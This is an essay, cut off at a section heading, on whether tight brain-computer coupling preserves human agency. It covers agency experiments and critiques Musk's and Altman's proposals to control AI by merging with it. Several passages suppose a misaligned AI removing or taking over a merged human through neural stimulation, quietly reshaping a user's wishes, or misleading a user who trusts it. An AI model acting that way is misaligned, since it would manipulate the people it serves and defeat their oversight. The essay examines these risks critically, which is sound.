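# Does tight human-machine coupling preserve human agency or erode it?

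## Feeling in control and being in control

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device, such as a cursor or a robotic arm. Other machines work with the muscles. Electrical stimulators make a person's muscles contract, and some prosthetic hands respond to the muscles that remain after an amputation. A coupling is tight when the machine reads or drives a person so quickly and closely that the person cannot easily tell its contribution from their own. Some technologists propose that people could keep control of advanced artificial intelligence by joining with it in this way. Whether that could work depends partly on whether a person's feeling of being the author of an action tracks how far the outcome depends on what that person wants. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied this question in simpler settings.

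People can feel in control of a machine when they are not. *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis* (Reimer, 2020) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who sat at a gaming machine in a toy store and worked the joystick while a monkey on the screen hopped over barrels. Wegner thought he was playing, but the machine was showing its pre-game demo and the joystick did nothing. He really was moving the joystick, as the philosopher O'Connor later pointed out, but he was wrong about what it did.

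### Agency, ownership and control

The *sense of agency* is the experience of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes this experience from who actually did what, because people can feel that they did something they did not do, or do something without feeling responsible for the result.

Psychologists also distinguish an immediate feeling of agency from a considered judgement. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes the feeling as a "background buzz of control" that accompanies voluntary actions when people are not thinking about them. People make the judgement when they ask whether they caused a particular event, drawing on beliefs and context as well as bodily signals. Suppose a person alone in a room presses a switch and something unexpected happens. The surprise weakens the feeling,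 but the person may still conclude "that was me", since nobody else was there.

The *sense of ownership* is the experience that a body part is one's own. Schofield, Battraw and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Cooperation to Promote Forgiving Interactions With Autonomous Machines*, call it a feeling of "mineness". Experimenters can produce it even for a rubber hand. It can also occur without a sense of agency. One patient with alien hand syndrome, a neurological disorder, had a left hand that groped for nearby objects, picked at her clothes and grasped her throat while she slept. She never denied that the arm was hers, though she slept with it tied down.

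*Actual control* is the degree to which the outcome would have been different if the person had wanted something different. A single success can't establish it, because the same outcome might have happened whatever the person wanted. The monkey cleared the barrels just as Wegner wanted, but it would have cleared them anyway. Many pedestrian-crossing buttons also give no actual control. Moore cites a survey of New York crossings which found that most of the buttons had no effect because timers ran the lights. The lights still change after people press, so few notice that the button did nothing.

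### Two theories of the feeling

The *comparator model* is the theory that the sense of agency arises when feedback matches the brain's prediction of a movement's result. It works in five steps:

1. A person has a goal, such as touching a cup, and the brain computes a command for the muscles.
2. The brain sends the command to the muscles and keeps a copy, which researchers call the efference copy.
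3. An internal model uses the copy to predict the movement and the sensations that should follow.
4. The arm moves, and the senses register what actually happened.
5. The brain compares the prediction with the result. A match produces a sense of agency and a mismatch reduces it.

The model comes from research on motor control, where prediction lets the brain correct a movement before slower sensory feedback arrives. It also fits the fact that sensations from one's own movements feel weaker than the same sensations from outside, which is why people cannot tickle themselves. If the model is right, a device that reliably delivers the predicted result should feel like part of one's own action, whether the person or the machine worked out the details. Haggard points out, however, that a perfect match leaves no error signal, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive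 experience of control.

*Retrospective inference* is the theory that people infer after an action whether they caused it, based on whether the result fits what they had in mind. The best-known version comes from Wegner and Wheatley's *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999). They propose that people, after perceiving an action, interpret a thought they had about it as its cause if three conditions hold. The thought must come shortly before the action (priority), it must fit the action (consistency), and the action must have no other obvious cause (exclusivity).

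Wegner and Wheatley illustrate this with a tree on a windless day. Someone looks at a branch and thinks it is about to move, and it does. Then this happens again. The person would probably have an eerie feeling of moving the branch. The feeling would not arise if the branch moved before the thought, if something else moved instead, or if a lumberjack were visibly shaking it. Wegner and Wheatley think people are in much the same position with their own arms and legs.

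### The "I Spy" experiment

To test the role of timing, Wegner and Wheatley recruited 51 undergraduates and paired each with a confederate, an assistant posing as another participant. The two sat facing each other with their fingertips on a small board on top of a computer mouse, and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small toys from the children's book *I Spy*. Every 30 seconds or so they had to stop, and each then privately marked a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop". The researchers scored the marks from 0 to 100.

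The participant and the confederate both wore headphones. The participant heard music and single words, and believed the confederate was hearing different words. On most trials the confederate let the participant make the stop. On four trials the confederate followed recorded instructions to land on a particular toy, such as a swan. The participant heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

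Participants rated these forced stops 52 on average, compared with 56 for the stops they were free to make. They rated forced stops higher when they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after. Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether hearing a toy named drew participants towards it. On free trials, participants stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from a toy they had just heard named and 7.83 centimetres from it when the word referred to something else, a difference well within what chance would produce.

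The data are sparse because the confederate often failed to force the stop. Each timing had only 27 to 40 usable ratings, and just eight participants had usable ratings for all four timings. The effect of timing was still statistically significant (p < .05).

Reimer, a philosopher, objects to the interpretation because "How much did you intend the stop?" could mean "did my thought cause it?" but could just as well mean "how much did my hand contribute?" Both people had their hands on the board and responded to each other's pushes throughout, so participants may have helped to move it on the forced trials. Reimer takes the closeness of 52 and 56 as a sign that both kinds of stop were joint actions. He also reports that the philosopher Markus Schlosser objects to the wider claim that conscious will is an illusion, on the grounds that there is plenty of evidence that the brain processes underlying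 intentions cause actions.

The wider claim does seem to go well beyond the experiment, because people can misjudge their part in a contrived joint task even if their intentions normally cause what they do. The narrower result matters more for human-machine coupling, and it holds even on Reimer's reading. Participants gave almost the same ratings to stops the confederate had planned as to stops they were free to choose themselves, and a well-timed word raised their ratings without giving them any more control over where the cursor went.

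People can also easily be led to make the opposite error and credit someone else with their own actions. Wegner and Fuller asked students to sense the "unconscious muscle movements" of a partner whose fingers rested on theirs, and to answer yes-no questions on the partner's behalf. The partner was a confederate who heard none of the questions, yet the students answered 87% of them correctly. The answers therefore came from the students, but the students attributed 37% of the influence to the partner.

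### Predictions, goals and help from a machine

In "I Spy", having the result in mind was enough to shift the ratings. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the feeling of control depends on the result matching the person's goal or matching the brain's prediction, which are normally hard to separate. In each of two experiments, 16 people moved a pen on a tablet to send an invisible cursor into a target area, while a cloak hid their arms. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but on some trials the colour was false.

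People felt more responsible when the target turned green and less when it turned red, and the accuracy of their movement made little or no difference. Under the comparator model, a person who aimed badly but saw green should have felt less agency, because the result did not match the miss predicted from the motor command. Schreiner and colleagues conclude that the feeling comes from comparing results with goals. They concede that a self-serving bias, in which people claim successes and disown failures, would produce the same pattern. They also cannot say whether participants noticed their own errors.

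Their paper describes earlier experiments that more closely resemble working with an AI assistant. People steered a dot towards a target with arrow keys, and in one condition a computer blocked every keypress that would have sent the dot the wrong way. Participants reported feeling more in control in that condition, even though they had less control over the dot. Similarly, typists take credit when a program secretly corrects their typing and accept blame for errors it inserts.

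Moore thinks neither theory is sufficient alone. On his cue-integration view, the brain combines bodily signals with outside evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, likewise argue that prediction and after-the-fact inference both contribute. A paralysed person who moves a cursor with a neural implant gets no sensation of a moving limb, so visible results and beliefs about the device should contribute more to their feeling of control.

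### Measuring the feeling

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask a yes-no question. In one experiment that Moore describes, people tapped a gloved finger while watching slightly delayed video of a gloved hand, and had to say whether the hand was theirs or an experimenter's. It was always theirs, but their answers kept switching. Rating scales capture degrees of agency, but the wording matters because questions about intention, responsibility and control measure different things. People may also give the answer they think the researcher wants.

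To avoid these problems, many researchers use *intentional binding*, the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were. In the standard version, a person watches a rotating clock hand and presses a key, and a tone follows 250 milliseconds later. The person then reports where the hand was at the keypress or at the tone. People place the press slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than when either occurs alone. Haggard and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2002, found no such compression when the movement was passive. In a simpler version, people estimate the interval directly.

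Several groups now doubt that binding measures agency at all. Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, used virtual reality to match what people saw and when they saw it, and found equally strong binding with and without an intentional action. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, made voluntary and passive movements similarly predictable, and the difference in binding between them disappeared.

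The experiment by Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, is perhaps the most problematic for the measure, because it varied whether people felt responsible and held almost everything else constant. In both conditions, participants pressed a key and saw a shape change colour. In one, the shape had already been changing colour repeatedly, so the last change seemed bound to happen anyway. People reported feeling responsible only in the other condition, but binding was the same in both. The effect is also inconsistent across individuals. The conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another showed an effect in the wrong direction for either the action or the outcome.

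Some researchers still defend the measure. In *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), Zhao, Dang and colleagues, including Haggard, pooled 75 published studies and found that binding increases with how voluntary the action is. But critics argue that the usual designs confound intention with movement or predictability, and pooling cannot remove a flaw that the studies share. For now, a binding result without a direct report is weak evidence about what someone felt.

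### Measuring control with a hidden goal

Even a good measure of how much control a person feels can't show how much they have. That requires a *hidden-goal test*, in which the experimenter gives the person a goal without telling the helper or machine, then checks whether the outcome matches that goal. The experimenter should pick the goal at random, because otherwise the machine could do well just by predicting the person's habits.

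With two possible outcomes, A and B, a simple score is:

control = P(outcome A when the person wants A) − P(outcome A when the person wants B)

A score of 1 means the outcome always follows the person's wish, and 0 means the wish makes no difference. A negative score means the device tends to do the opposite.

In a hypothetical example, a paralysed user directs a robotic arm through a BCI to fetch either a cup or a phone. Without assistance, the arm fetches the cup in 80% of trials in which the user wants the cup and 20% of trials in which the user wants the phone. The control score is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The engineers then add software that biases the arm towards the cup, because the user usually asks for it. The arm then fetches the cup in 96% of trials in which the user wants it, but also in 60% of trials in which the user wants the phone. The score falls to 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36.

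The user could easily miss this loss in daily use. If they want the cup nine times out of ten, the arm brings the right object about 90% of the time with assistance (0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.40), compared with 80% without it. Judging by the dot experiments, the user would probably feel more in control as well.

Assistance need not have this effect. Software that cleaned up the user's signal without favouring either object might fetch the cup on 95% of trials when the user wants it and on 5% when they want the phone, for a score of 0.90.

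### Five things a person may control

A single score can also hide which part of an action belongs to the person. Separating five parts helps, and the example of a passenger in a lift illustrates them.

| Part of the action | Question | In a lift |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Who chose the result to aim for? | The passenger chooses the floor |
| Start | Who set the action off? | The passenger presses the button |
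| Execution | Who or what worked out the movement? | The lift's motor controller |
| Stopping | Who could halt it once it began? | The passenger, if there is a working stop button |
| Settings | Who decides how the device responds? | The building's owner, who decides which floors a key card opens |

The goal, the start and the execution correspond roughly to three levels of intention that the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie set out in 2008. In Haggard's summary, the distal level concerns the larger aim, the proximal level concerns the choice of what to do now, and the motor level concerns the bodily movement. For example, someone who clicks a button on a travel website controls a finger movement to bring about a trip abroad. Most laboratory studies concern control of the bodily movement. On stopping, Haggard considers the option of not acting at all central to agency and responsibility.

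Settings are easy to overlook because they are usually fixed before the action begins. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using several household robots and to rate their sense of agency on a five-point scale. Ratings were an estimated 0.9 points lower when the robot acted autonomously on the user's own program than when the user steered it, and about 2 points lower when an outside operator steered it. Participants were responding to descriptions and a video, so the ratings show what people expect to feel rather than what they would feel after a month with the robot.

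Experimenters can calculate the hidden-goal score separately for some of the five. For stopping, it is the chance that the device stops when the person wants it to stop, minus the chance that it stops when the person wants it to continue. The goal itself is harder to test because the experimenter assigns the goals. An assistant that gradually changed what people wanted in ordinary life could still score a perfect 1 in the laboratory. A score also applies only to the settings used in the test, so anyone who can change those settings can change the score.

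## The proposal to keep control of AI by merging with it

The merger proposal is the claim that humans can stay in control of advanced AI, or keep pace with it, by joining with it. Its best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil also want people to merge with machines, and both have joined companies working towards it. Their reasons vary, and only some have to do with control.

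### The advocates and their companies

The writer Tim Urban published the fullest account of the proposal in 2017, in the Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, which draws on conversations with Musk. Musk told him that people with phones are already cyborgs, but that they communicate with their devices slowly, through a "tiny straw", because they have to speak or tap with their fingers. He wanted to replace speech and tapping with an interface to the whole brain, which would connect each person to a personal AI system in the cloud.

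Musk calls the merged AI a "digital tertiary layer" because he sees the brain as already having two main layers. The limbic system is involved in emotion and basic drives, and the cortex does the reasoning and planning. The AI would be a third layer that feels like part of the person. Urban imagines that when the AI solved a problem, the person would think "I got it" rather than "My AI got it", and that disagreeing with the AI would feel like being undecided. He admits that the idea made sense to him only for moments at a time.

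Musk was in a hurry because he feared that a small group would monopolise AI or that AI would escape human control. He hoped instead that billions of people, each with an AI extension, would make decisions about the future together. Urban pointed out that a merged person would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that a faster connection would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct".

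His case has changed little since. In September 2026 he told China's state broadcaster that human communication peaks at about 100 bits per second while computers exchange trillions, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). He said that anything that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment between people and machines, and that otherwise an AI talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree. He also conceded that present devices fall far short of the speed he wants, according to 凤凰网's longer account of the interview, *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

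For now, Neuralink's work is medical. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and received his implant in January 2024, as the journalist Ashlee Vance recounts in *The Merge*, a profile for *Life* magazine. More than 30 people have since taken part in the company's studies. In November 2026 US regulators allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial, a late-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental.

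Altman made his own case in a 2017 blog post also titled *The Merge*. He thought the merger had already begun and would happen gradually. It could happen through electrodes in the brain, he wrote, or people could "become really close friends with a chatbot". He called the merger "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected conflict between two species that both wanted to be dominant.

In January 2026 Altman and five co-founders launched Merge Labs with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Their first plan is to detect neural activity with ultrasound, using proteins to make the signals easier to pick up. The founders told Core Memory, in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, that the work would probably take many years, and most of the technology does not yet exist in a form that a medical device could use. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's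 mission as maximising "human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI also expects such interfaces to need AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. The AI would therefore help work out what the person wanted as well as carry it out.

Kurzweil, who has long predicted that technology will let people exceed the limits of their brains, became an adviser to a company called Subsense in September 2026. Subsense hopes to send magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and communicate with them through a cap. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is still experimenting on mice and that the cap it showed was a mock-up. Kurzweil complains that phones slow people's access to AI, but the reason he gives for merging with it is that humans exist to "expand who we are", a goal someone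 could hold without expecting the merger to keep AI under control.

### The bandwidth argument

Musk's main argument concerns bandwidth, the amount of information a connection can carry per second. It depends on four premises:

1. People can control an AI only if they can communicate with it fast enough to influence what it does.
2. The body is what slows them down, because they have to use their fingers, voice, eyes and ears.
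3. A direct connection to the brain would carry much more information.
4. The AI will act on what people communicate.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister dispute the second premise in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is enough to specify a choice between two equally likely options. Someone typing 120 words a minute produces about that much, because each letter of English carries only around one bit when context makes some letters likelier than others. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, so Zheng and Meister place the limit in the brain rather than the fingers. They predict that Musk would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through a brain implant.

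A similar problem arises with information going into the brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the eyes already deliver data quickly and making sense of it is the slow step. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, make the same point in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To outdo a screen, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing thoughts and beliefs, and nobody knows what format the brain stores them in.

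The neuroscientist Christof Koch has called for a "crash program" of brain implants to keep up with AI. In Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, the science writer John Horgan replied that Koch himself had once told him there might be no universal code for how neurons process information.

A defender of the bandwidth argument could answer that 10 bits per second is the speed of people's actions, and that their thoughts might be faster. In Urban's essay, another neuroscientist, Moran Cerf, estimates that people think at 30 bits per second. At that rate, reading thoughts directly would be three times faster than typing, which would be useful but well short of the "many orders of magnitude" that Musk hoped for.

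OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how much faster communication would have to become. *Live Science* reported in September 2026, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had solved a famous problem about these equations in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours. A person who watched the whole time without sleeping would have had 316,800 seconds, or about 0.36 seconds for each hour of an agent's work. The table shows how much the person could communicate in that time on each estimate.

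| Estimate of human speed | Bits per agent-hour | Equivalent in English text |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Meister: 10 bits per second | 3.6 | About 4 letters |
| Cerf: 30 bits per second | 10.8 | About 11 letters |
| Musk: 100 bits per second at peak | 36 | About 36 letters |

Even on Musk's figure, the person could send each agent only one instruction an hour, about the length of "check the second step for an error". To give every agent 10 bits per second, the person would need to communicate at 100,000 bits per second. The pseudonymous forum writer niplav adds in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that a fixed improvement would not last. If an interface made people twice as good at supervising AI, the gain would disappear once the AI became twice as fast or twice as capable.

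### Directing goals without watching every step

Watching everything is too high a standard, however. A person who hires builders can decide what they build without seeing them lay each brick, and someone who sets goals for AI agents might control the outcome in the same way.

A person can set a goal with little bandwidth. Picking one goal from a list of a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits, or two seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate. An order to stop takes one bit. People need more time to find out whether the work has gone wrong and should be stopped.

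Random checks would help with that. Suppose 1% of the 880,000 agent-hours contained a serious error, and a reviewer could tell in 15 minutes whether a given agent-hour contained one. The reviewer could check 300 randomly chosen agent-hours in 75 hours, with a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But if only one agent-hour contained an error, the chance of finding it in a sample of that size would be about 0.03%. The reviewer could also ask other AI systems to search for problems and summarise them, but would depend on those systems to report what they found.

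This seems to be the best reply to the arithmetic, but it undermines Musk's reason for wanting an implant. If people can keep control by setting goals and checking samples, they can do it with a keyboard. They need the AI to pursue the goals they set, and the bandwidth argument assumes that it will. niplav similarly argues that if no way of interacting with an AI makes it safe at ordinary speed, faster interaction won't help much.

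Bandwidth could still matter for goals that are hard to put into words. Musk told Urban that language compresses thoughts and loses some of their content. An AI that received more of the original thought might better understand what the person meant. niplav describes a version in which an AI presents possible outcomes, a person's brain signals how desirable each one is, and the AI works towards those the person rates highest. A person with an implant might also be able to follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and spot a dangerous plan.

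This is the most promising use of a fast interface, partly because it concerns what the AI should aim for as well as how quickly people can give orders. But, as niplav recognises, the brain may hold no clear record of what a person ultimately values, separate from passing wishes and habits. The AI would have to infer those values from the signals, and if it relied on what the person usually wants, it could fail in the same way as the robotic arm biased towards the cup.

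### Whether humans could keep pace

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that enhanced humans could compete with superintelligent AI. They compare enhancing humans for this purpose to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but engineers would not have managed to build one before cars, or even soon after. If a person with an implant could control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

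Competition could also push people out of a partnership that worked at first. The roboticist Michael Milford argues in The Conversation that humans might at first fill gaps in a machine's abilities, such as judging context, but that there will be less reason to include them as the machine improves. niplav expects the human half of a merged pair to become the bottleneck once AI surpasses humans at most of the relevant tasks. Organisations that used AI alone would then outperform those that kept a person in each decision.

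These are strong objections to the hope of keeping pace with AI, but keeping control is a different aim. Company boards and parliaments direct people who know more and work faster than they do. A government could require human approval for certain decisions even where approval slowed the work. Such a rule would be hard to keep if rivals had no equivalent, so it would probably need wide agreement. Altman's 2017 post ends with a call for worldwide coordination, which he thought would take time.

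Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to pursue enhancement, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger, but they don't think it can replace a halt to AI development. Musk's "directionally correct" is compatible with much of this. He was claiming that a faster connection would improve the odds, and someone could accept that but doubt it would improve them by much.

### The cortex analogy

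Musk's second argument would apply even if AI far surpassed humans. In Wait But Why, he proposes that a closely connected AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex does to the limbic system. The cortex plans much better than the limbic system, yet people use it to find food, sex and comfort, which the limbic system helps make them want. If an AI served the cortex in the same way, people could keep setting the aims.

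This is reassuring only if the cortex reliably serves the limbic system and does so because the two are closely connected, and if an AI with a similar connection would behave in a similar way.

The cortex can defy the older drives, though, as it does when people diet, use contraception or take vows of celibacy. Urban's essay even includes proposals to defeat those drives with brain interfaces. Cerf hopes that people will be able to enjoy the experience of eating cake without eating any, and the writer Ramez Naam imagines telling software to turn down his sugar cravings. In both cases, the part of the person that plans gets around what another part wants, or changes what it wants. An AI that treated the cortex this way could give people the feeling of having what they want, or alter their wishes to make them easier to satisfy.

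The comparison also relies on a doubtful picture of the brain. The psychologist Joseph Cesario and colleagues argue in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020) that brains did not evolve by adding rational layers on top of older emotional ones. Reasoning and emotion depend on networks spanning many regions. niplav calls Musk's comparison "leaky" because the limbic system is not well described as a smarter optimiser with goals different from the cortex's. In Musk's version the smarter partner is the cortex, so niplav seems to have the roles reversed, but the objection holds either way because two regions of one brain are unlike a person and a separate system that may have goals of its own.

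Even if the cortex did reliably serve older brain regions, their connection might not be the reason. They evolved together in bodies that survived or died as a whole, so neither could do well at the other's expense. An AI in the cloud did not evolve with its user, and it could keep running after the user died.

A supporter could reply that engineers might recreate this shared fate, for example by training an AI to depend on its user's approval and having it shut down whenever the user disconnected. That might well make the AI safer, but the safety would come from the training and the shutdown rule, which engineers could also apply to an AI on an ordinary laptop.

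### An AI that is part of us

The third argument is about rivalry. Altman reasons that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, because only one can be. Musk told Urban that an AI is more likely to turn on people the more it is "other", and that with a close enough connection it would not be "other" at all. Put more formally:

1. Rivals are separate parties that want things they cannot both have.
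2. A person and an AI that have merged are a single party.
3. Therefore the AI cannot be the person's rival.

But "a single party" can mean either one connected system, which an implant might create, or one set of aims, which the conclusion requires. A connected system can still work against itself, as the patient with alien hand syndrome found.

niplav thinks that merging could actually make matters worse. An AI with goals of its own would have a reason to remove any human who could interfere with them, and a merged human would be in a good position to interfere. If the interface could also stimulate neurons, the AI might be able to take control of the person directly. People have at least some practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but none at resisting it through their neurons. An interface that only read the brain would avoid this danger. It would also give up much of what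 Musk and Urban have in mind, since the AI's answers could not then arrive as thoughts.

Altman's proposal relies on care as well as connection. He wants "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and if an AI did care about people's well-being, that would go a long way towards preventing the conflict he fears, even without a physical connection. As examples of the merger so far, he writes that phones control people and tell them what to do, that social media feeds determine how they feel, and that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms wanted. If this is a merger, it has already reduced people's control in some respects.

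The best reply is that the aims of a person and an AI can converge over time. An AI that spent years with one person could learn that person's values in great detail, and the person could correct its mistakes every day. This is plausible, but the AI would also influence the person. If the two came to agree, the person would not be able to tell from the inside whether the AI had learned what they wanted or they had gradually come to want what the AI offered.

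Musk also argues that if billions of people each had a powerful AI, they could check one another, and no single person or group could easily dominate. This would require wide access to comparable systems and independence from the companies that maintained them. It would also matter whether people had merged freely. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that some in Silicon Valley expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Someone who accepted an implant because they could not find work without one might control what it did each day, but would have had little choice about merging.

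### Being part of a mind

Musk's claim that an AI could be "you", and not just a tool you use, has some support in philosophy. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include objects outside the skull. In their main example, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers contend that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

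A notebook would qualify only if its owner, like Otto, has it with him constantly, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there without question. Clark and Chalmers are less sure whether he must also have consciously accepted the information at some point in the past. A brain interface to a personal AI could be easier to access and more automatically trusted than any notebook. It would less easily meet the condition of past acceptance, because an AI produces conclusions its user has never considered.

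Many philosophers reject the extended mind, but even if Clark and Chalmers are right, a part of a person's mind need not be under that person's control. Someone could secretly change "53rd" to "51st" in Otto's notebook, and he would walk to the wrong street, confident that he had remembered correctly. The automatic trust that helps make the notebook part of his mind also makes the tampering effective. An AI system writes its own entries, so it could mislead a person without anyone tampering with them.

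Whether an AI is part of someone is a separate question from whether that person controls it. Cravings, phobias and unwanted thoughts are part of people's minds, but people have only limited control over them. People also control many things that are not part of them, such as lifts and light switches.

A merged person might find them hard to tell apart. If someone is puzzling over a problem and their AI places an answer directly in their thoughts, the answer would come close to meeting all three of Wegner and Wheatley's conditions for feeling like the person's own work. Urban may well be right that the person would think "I got it", but they would probably think so even if the AI had chosen that answer from several good ones to suit someone else's purposes.

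All three arguments assume that a close connection ensures that the person still decides what the person and the machine do together. Researchers can test this assumption with existing devices, although no experiment can yet test a merger with a superintelligent AI. If the assumption is true, people should get what they want more reliably as the connection becomes closer, including in hidden-goal tests, and they should notice when the machine does something they don't want.

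## What people feel when a brain-controlled cursor or hand disobeys them

People usually notice when a brain-controlled cursor or hand does the opposite of what they want. They are much worse at noticing when it does what they want but would have done so without their input. Researchers found this by secretly changing the connection between people's brain activity and the device, then asking them whether they felt in control.

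### How a motor BCI works

A motor BCI responds to movements a person attempts or imagines. Most healthy volunteers use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of very large numbers of neurons. Some paralysed people have an implant in the motor cortex, the region that sends movement commands towards the muscles. The implant records much smaller groups of neurons, so its signal is clearer.

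Both kinds work in roughly the same way:

1. The person attempts or imagines a few movements on cue while the system records their brain activity.
2. The *decoder*, the algorithm that estimates the intended command, learns which pattern of activity goes with which movement. With EEG, the patterns are usually changes in rhythms of 8 to 30 cycles per second. These rhythms weaken over the left side of the brain when someone imagines moving their right hand, and over the right side when they imagine moving their left.
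3. The decoder compares new activity with the patterns many times a second and picks the best match.
4. The device makes the corresponding movement.
5. The person sees or feels the result and can adjust what they are doing.

A decoder can output only the categories it was trained on. If those are "left hand" and "right hand", it will classify a daydream as one or the other.

BCIs are useful for studying the sense of agency because software translates the command into movement. It is hard to make someone command one movement of an ordinary arm and feel another, but with a BCI, an experimenter can reverse a movement by multiplying the decoder's output by −1.

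### A cursor that went the wrong way

Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining that they were clasping the hand on that side. On each trial an arrow showed them which way to go, and they had up to six seconds to reach the edge of the screen. They then reported, yes or no, whether they had felt that they were controlling the cursor. The researchers dismissed anyone who still couldn't steer reliably after five blocks of training.

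On some trials the cursor followed the decoder normally. On others the researchers delayed it by up to 3.75 seconds, reversed it, or moved it at random without using the brain signals. They mixed the trials together and told people to keep imagining the cued hand even if the cursor went the wrong way.

The decoder had no information about the arrow's direction, so the trials amount to a hidden-goal test. Its estimate matched the arrow about 77% of the time. With normal feedback, the control score for the cursor's direction at any moment was therefore about 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54.

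| What the cursor did | Control score | Trials on which people felt in control |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the decoder at once | 0.54 | 84% |
| Followed the decoder 3.75 seconds late | Probably below 0.54 | 58% |
| Went the opposite way | −0.54 without a delay | 20–34%, depending on the delay |
| Moved at random | 0 | 39% |

The figure for random movement comes from all 15 people, and the other figures come from eight of them. The longest delay probably reduced people's control as well as their feeling of control, because for the first 3.75 seconds the cursor could not respond to anything they had imagined since it appeared.

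After the reversal, people's brain activity still determined the cursor's direction. Someone who knew about the reversal could have steered about as well as before by imagining the left hand to go right. But people did not know, and their instructions prevented them from adapting. They lost the feeling of control because the cursor went the wrong way, although they were still causing its movement.

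The comparator model and retrospective inference both predict that people will feel less agency when the cursor is reversed, because its movement matches neither what they would have predicted nor what they had in mind. On average, this feeling fell as the control score fell, so it was also a fair guide to how well the cursor served people.

People had no control on the random trials but felt in control on 39% of them. This rate varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. With only about 19 of these trials per person, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 11 points, so some people were more easily convinced than others that they were in control.

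People tended to say yes when the cursor happened to go the right way. On random trials, they were as likely to say yes as no when it moved in the cued direction about 65% of the time. On normal trials the figure was 62%, so random movement in the right direction convinced people almost as easily as movement they controlled.

Evans and colleagues then checked whether the quality of people's brain signals affected their answers beyond the effect of what they saw. Once they had accounted for how much of the time the cursor moved the right way, the decoder's performance explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in the answers. If the cursor moved the right way 70% of the time on two trials, once because the person produced a clear signal and once by luck, knowing which trial was which would hardly help predict the person's answers.

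People seem to have judged their control by watching the cursor rather than by sensing how well they were imagining the movement. Brain signals still affected the feeling of control indirectly, because on normal trials a clear signal moved the cursor the right way. The figure may understate what people could sense, since everyone in the experiment had passed the same training test and an EEG decoder measures imagined movement only crudely.

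These results fit retrospective inference better than the comparator model. The arrow gave people a direction to think of, the cursor moved that way, and they could see no other cause. Evans and colleagues suggest that prediction might matter more in people with more practice.

In a second group of seven people, delays of up to a second made no detectable difference to the feeling. With ordinary movements, people can notice delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds. EEG systems are slow, and this one averaged brain activity over a second, so people had no reason to expect a prompt response. A one-second delay would give software plenty of time to alter their commands.

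### A paralysed man's own hand

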